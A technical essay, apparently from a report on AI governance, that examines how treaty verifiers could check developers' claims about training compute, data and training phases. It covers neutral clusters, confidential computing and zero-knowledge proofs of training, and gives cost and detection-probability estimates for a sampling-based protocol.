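Layered verification gives the Verifier several chances to catch the same violation. If three independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5 percent. But a well-informed violator will look for whichever of the Verifier's tasks has the weakest coverage. If the Verifier has only a 20 percent chance of noticing undeclared work in a known data centre, the violator will hide the run there, and the overall chance of detection will be about 20 percent, no matter how well the Verifier re-runs logs.

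The layers may also fail together, since a state that can keep its engineers silent weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. But getting around a technical check usually takes specialists, any of whom could talk. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although they expect automation to reduce such numbers.

Some researchers hoped in 2025 that the relation between power and operations could be modelled with small errors for any given type of work. The later A100 measurements make the sensor layer look weaker, because the Verifier doesn't know what type of work is hidden. For now, evidence that a log is complete would have to come more from chip registers, inspections and people.

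### Claims about data and missing phases

Showing that a document was in the training data is easier than showing that compute stayed below a limit. The developer can prove with a few hashes that the document belongs to the committed dataset, and the Verifier can re-run the segment that used it.

Showing that the training data excluded something is harder than showing that compute stayed under a limit, because small omissions from the log matter more. A log that leaves out 1 percent of the training understates compute by about 1 percent, but a few unlogged documents can make a claim about the data false, and random checks would probably miss them.

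Searching the logged data takes little compute. Running a model with a billion weights over all 15.6 trillion of Llama's training tokens would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.1 percent of the compute used for training. Recognising forbidden material, such as biological sequences, is harder because a developer could disguise it. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data's statistics with those of ordinary text, tracing samples to their origin, or having a capable AI model inspect them. All three methods have gaps. Measuring compute doesn't require recognising what the data is, because every operation counts regardless of its purpose.

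Verifying a claim that a developer skipped a phase of training, such as reinforcement learning, also requires a complete history. The phase can use very little compute compared with the rest of training. The treaty proposal that Rahman examines would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform in about six months. That is less than 0.01 percent of the yearly compute of a site with 100,000 chips. The Verifier would have to rely on the weights rather than the site's compute accounts, checking that the model in use matches the last logged checkpoint and repeating the check after every update.

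The rule also has to define the phase. A developer might have a model write many answers, keep the ones that score best and train on them as ordinary text. This resembles reinforcement learning in purpose, but each gradient step looks like normal training. To classify it, the Verifier would need to know who or what wrote the text and why the developer kept it, and a standard transcript may not record either.

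## Checking a log without seeing it

Re-running part of a log requires the files that developers protect most. The last checkpoint is the finished model, so anyone who copies it can use the model without paying for the training. The data, settings and code would show a rival how to build the next model. Hashes reveal none of this, but a Verifier can't re-run training from hashes. Either the check has to happen somewhere the Verifier can't take anything out of, or the Prover has to demonstrate the result without showing the files.

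### A neutral cluster

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, an isolated set of machines that both sides trust. When a check is due, the Prover loads the actual files into the cluster, where they must match the hashes the Prover reported earlier. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments and tests whether the training complied with the rules. The Verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

Unless what leaves the cluster is limited, a test program could copy out the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest, for a similar arrangement, that the Prover confirm in advance that the Verifier's tests can output only something like "pass" or "fail".

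The computing is affordable. Re-running 1 percent of the largest Llama training run would take about 11,000 chip-days on H100s at 40 percent of full speed, so a cluster of 1,000 chips could do it in 11 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $530,000. Building a site that neither side can tamper with is harder. The Prover worries that the machines will leak its model, and the Verifier worries that they will report a pass regardless of the result. Baker and colleagues include small clusters that two parties can jointly secure in their list of infrastructure still to be built.

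The neutral cluster also has to stay compatible with the developer's hardware as it changes. Shavit expects this to be quite challenging, and suggests a way to simplify the cluster. The Verifier could ask for extra information about a segment, such as a series of closely spaced checkpoints with steadily falling loss. The Prover would compute the answer in its own data centre and the cluster would only check it, so the cluster wouldn't need to be equipped for large-scale training. This works only if a Prover with a false transcript can't produce valid answers, which nobody has shown.

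Confidential computing could replace the neutral site with protected chips. Both parties would inspect a program, send it encrypted data, and receive a signed result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined for confidential safety tests. But the chips would have to withstand a state that wanted to steal the model or falsify the result. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024.

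### What a zero-knowledge proof does

With a zero-knowledge proof, the files could stay on the Prover's machines. The Prover convinces the Verifier that a computation on committed data gave a certain result, and the Verifier learns nothing else. If the claimed result is false, the Prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the Verifier accepts.

A simple check on matrix multiplication shows how someone can verify a calculation without repeating it. Suppose the Prover claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The Verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

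A(Br) = Cr

If C is right, the two sides always agree. If C is wrong, they almost always differ, because the Prover didn't know r when it chose C. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 800 million multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 4.4 trillion.

Freivalds' algorithm doesn't hide the matrices from the Verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related methods to committed numbers. The most common of these methods for neural networks, the sumcheck protocol, verifies a claimed total. In each round, the Verifier sends a random number and the Prover answers with a short formula, which halves the remaining problem. A total of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, after which the Verifier only has to check one value against the commitment. For functions that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, both sides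 use a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and the Prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

All this takes place in a finite field, a system of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. Sums there are exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

### Earlier proofs of training

Sun and Zhang presented *zkDL* (2023) as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL took less than a second to prove each training step of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Garg and colleagues published a proof of training in 2023 for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In 2024, Kaizen combined the proofs of successive steps into one short proof. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for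 VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended such proofs to language models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The proof covers the network's predictions, the gradients and the update. For one step on a single training example, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on an Nvidia A100, and the commitments it requires took another 156 to 554 seconds. The Verifier needed less than four seconds to check the proof.

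According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. The paper also lists a newer system, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), that takes 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on two to four chips and can combine the steps of a run into one certificate. These systems could already be useful to a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. Frontier pre-training is much harder to prove, because every weight changes at every step and each step processes millions of tokens.

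### Why these methods don't scale to frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that all earlier systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point. Training chips use floating-point numbers, whose point can move, and round at each step. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the checkpoints. Freivalds' algorithm illustrates why the conversion is hard to avoid. It compares two results that add the same numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding can make a correct product fail the test.

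A developer could train in fixed-point arithmetic, but that would mean changing how frontier models are trained. Otherwise, the Verifier must accept some difference between the proof and the log, and must again decide how large a difference it can safely ignore. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for instance, holds only "under quantization/approximation tolerances".

The other obstacle is cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion to prove. Conventional proofs of training also keep the data and weights private, but they usually reveal the training procedure because the Verifier must know which procedure it is checking. Many developers regard that procedure as a trade secret.

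### Proving samples of the real computation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these problems come from the way researchers have built such proofs, and that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. They propose proving randomly chosen pieces of the run in the arithmetic the chips used. The design requires bit-exact determinism so that the Prover can reproduce any step later.

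1. **Committing to the run.** Before training, the Prover publishes

   h = H( H(S) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀) )

   where H is a hash function, R a Merkle root, D the dataset, W₀ the starting weights, and ‖ means joining strings. S is a detailed description of one training step, down to the order of additions. The Verifier sees only its hash.

2. **Proving a first step.** The Verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step from W₀ and proves that it followed S. This ties the description to a computation that really ran.

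3. **Recording every step.** During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate results in each layer. The largest Llama model has 126 layers, so this gives 756 roots per step. Each step's record includes a hash of the previous one, which fixes their order.

4. **Observing the network.** A tap on the cables between servers hashes the traffic. Since training is deterministic, the Prover can later reproduce the traffic of any step, and the tap's hashes must match.

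5. **Choosing what to check.** The Verifier commits to a secret random seed before training. It reveals the seed only after signing the last record in the chain. The seed then determines which steps, layers and table entries the Prover has to prove.

6. **Answering the challenge.** The Prover loads the weights for a chosen step, repeats the calculation on its own chips, and passes the results to a proof program. The program confirms that they belong to the committed tables and recomputes the selected entries. If the tap saw an entry, the program also compares it with the tap's record.

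The Verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds. The Verifier learns the model's approximate size and its number of layers, but not the weights, the data or the description S.

This method takes less computation because the training runs outside the proof. Ordinary chips repeat the training step at normal speed, and the proof program checks only selected results. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and verifies the rounding with exact arithmetic. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every matrix product in one step of the largest Llama model would take 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or about 174 years on 1,024 chips at the speed they assume. Sampling reduces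 this to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, or about seven hours.

A claim about compute adds a running counter. The Prover commits to a maximum F_max before training, and each proof includes the rule

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

where F(t) is the total FLOP after step t and F_step(t) is the amount that S implies for that step. A Prover that went over the limit could no longer produce a valid proof. The Verifier wouldn't have to calculate the total from a log afterward.

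The proof still depends on the tap, the only record of the training that doesn't come from the Prover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a tap that the Verifier owns, but would accept network cards with signed firmware at first, although these offer less protection against a state that can tamper with firmware or the supply chain. Their security analysis doesn't cover a tap that an attacker has compromised or that cooperates with the Prover.

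### How much can the samples miss?

By default, the Verifier checks 4,605 random entries in each table of results it selects. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues round to 10⁻²⁰. The chance rises steeply when fewer entries are wrong. The last row of this table uses the output of one Llama layer for 2,048 tokens, which has about 33.6 million entries.

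| Wrong entries | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| One entry | 99.99% |

Attention outputs get only 500 checks, because each takes much more work to recompute. If 1 percent of these outputs deviate, the chance that the checks miss all of them is about 0.7 percent.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also applies only to a table that the Verifier has chosen to check. For the whole run, the larger risk is that the Verifier's sample contains no false steps. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the Verifier samples 1,000, the probability of missing all the false ones is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 23,000. The assurance about the run is therefore statistical, even though the proof of each sampled piece is cryptographic. As with re-running random segments, a single false step would probably escape. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call their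 scheme "detection-grade".

### Would it catch under-declared compute?

The paper's security appendix argues that under-declared compute is easier to catch than other falsehoods, and considers three cases.

- **A larger model.** If the layers are wider than declared, the committed weights have the wrong shape, and opening a single entry reveals this. If there are more layers than declared, the gradients don't match the description, and the tap sees too much traffic.
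- **More data.** If the Prover trained on α times as much data as it committed to, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps used undeclared data. Checking the inputs of Q random steps catches this with a probability of 1 − α^(−Q). For twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99 percent chance. For 10 percent more data, it takes 49.
- **More steps.** The servers exchange data at every step, so the tap can count the steps and compare the number with the Prover's records.

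Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run. The reasoning is convincing for extra training done during the declared run on machines that the tap monitors. The check on data volume is particularly useful because the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues can't detect undeclared data.

But the counter starts at zero when the run begins, so it doesn't count any earlier training that produced the starting weights. The appendix leaves proving where those weights came from to a later version, which would need an exact public specification of how a random number generator's output is turned into weights. Even with that proof, verifying one run can't rule out training on other machines.

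### What it would cost

The paper's estimate for the developer's overhead is 2 to 10 percent, most of it for deterministic training. This includes 0.5 to 1.5 percent for computing the Merkle roots, which assumes an optimised program that doesn't exist yet. The version the researchers tested added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, which would bring the total to about 3 to 11.5 percent.

The proofs would cost extra, about $14,000 for one covering all layers of a single step. The suggested mix for a run of 100,000 steps costs $326,000 and contains only ten of these proofs, along with about 10,000 cheaper checks of individual operations or layers. Proving 1,000 full steps, the number of samples used to calculate the 1 in 23,000 figure, would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of a $100 million budget. The cheaper checks can sample as many steps, but each catches only errors in the operation or layer it tests.

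These estimates may also be too low for real training, because they assume 2,048 tokens per step. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps average 156 million per step. The gradient for a single weight adds up contributions from every token in the batch, so proving even one sampled entry would take much more work. The Verifier could avoid this by also sampling from the partial sums that individual chips produce, but the estimates don't include this.

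Storage limits how long the Verifier can wait. Keeping the Llama weights for the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To answer questions about any step in the run, the Prover must keep everything or be able to recreate it exactly from saved checkpoints. Alternatively, the Verifier can inspect the run in stages and let the Prover delete the files for each stage once it has passed. If the Prover can't produce the files for a selected step, the Verifier must count that as a failure, because choosing another step would let the Prover avoid a check by losing inconvenient files.

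Nobody has built the system. The researchers estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, but this depends on progress in several fields at once. They compare this with six to ten years for specialised verification chips.

### What the design leaves out

The protocol covers pre-training of dense models. It does not yet cover four common features of frontier training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The Prover would also have to commit to which experts process each token, and prove those choices.
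- **Reinforcement learning.** The Prover would also have to prove that the model's recorded answers and their scores follow from what it committed to.
- **Traffic inside a server.** The tap sees only the cables between servers. When chips in the same server share the calculations of a layer, no independent device observes what they exchange.
- **Training across several data centres.** Different parties may control the links, and their records would have to agree.

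Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as extensions that don't require a new design, but leaving them all out excludes most current frontier training. For reinforcement learning, the researchers suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers, so the Prover doesn't have to prove the training of a second model.

They also list thirteen open problems and consider three of them critical. The first is writing a faster deterministic program for attention. The second is matching the tap's records to the Prover's tables. The packets the tap captures often contain partial sums, and their layout depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software. Researchers could modify that software, add a program that rearranges its output, or persuade Nvidia to support a fixed format. The third, which they call the riskiest, is proving backpropagation, the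 procedure that calculates the gradients.

Hardware faults could cause more trouble than their exclusion from this critical group implies. Large clusters have about one silent error, such as a flipped bit, for every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run the size of Llama's would contain roughly 100 to 1,000. If each affects a different step, a Verifier that samples 1 percent of the steps could expect to find one to ten errors in an honest run. The Verifier can't reject the run for these errors, but a dishonest developer could blame false steps on hardware faults too. Nobody has a reliable test to tell false steps from hardware errors, so even a system designed for exact results would have to tolerate some mismatches.

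### What nobody has proved about backpropagation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. Taken literally, that claim contradicts their account of earlier work. *zkDL* covered backpropagation in networks with millions of weights, and VeriLoRA did the same for language models with up to 13 billion weights, although it updated only the small matrices added to each model.

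Their detailed statement describes a narrower problem, which is that nobody has proved backpropagation for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. A solution would have to prove a training step for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer would need at least a million weights, and its gradients would have to match a real chip's to the last bit. That is a modest size, and the hard part is reproducing the chip's rounding through the whole calculation. If this is impossible, the researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol.

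Work published since then has solved parts of the problem for inference, which means running a finished model:

- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces a graphics chip's results exactly. It has to copy the order in which the chip adds blocks of numbers, and for one function it stores the chip's answer to every possible 32-bit input. A proof of training would need equally precise descriptions of the chip.
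- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) calculates how far rounding can move a result in a common 16-bit format. Honest runs of two small language models never exceeded these limits, but this is a limit on the error, not an exact match.
- *Sable* (2026) proves inference exactly, including for mixture-of-experts models, after converting the model to whole numbers. The conversion avoids floating-point rounding, so the proof covers a different calculation from the original model's.

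None of these covers gradients or weight updates. The training systems in Xia and colleagues' November review don't fill the gap either. All six provers they measured first convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, calls proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques, and instead proves how well a finished checkpoint performs.
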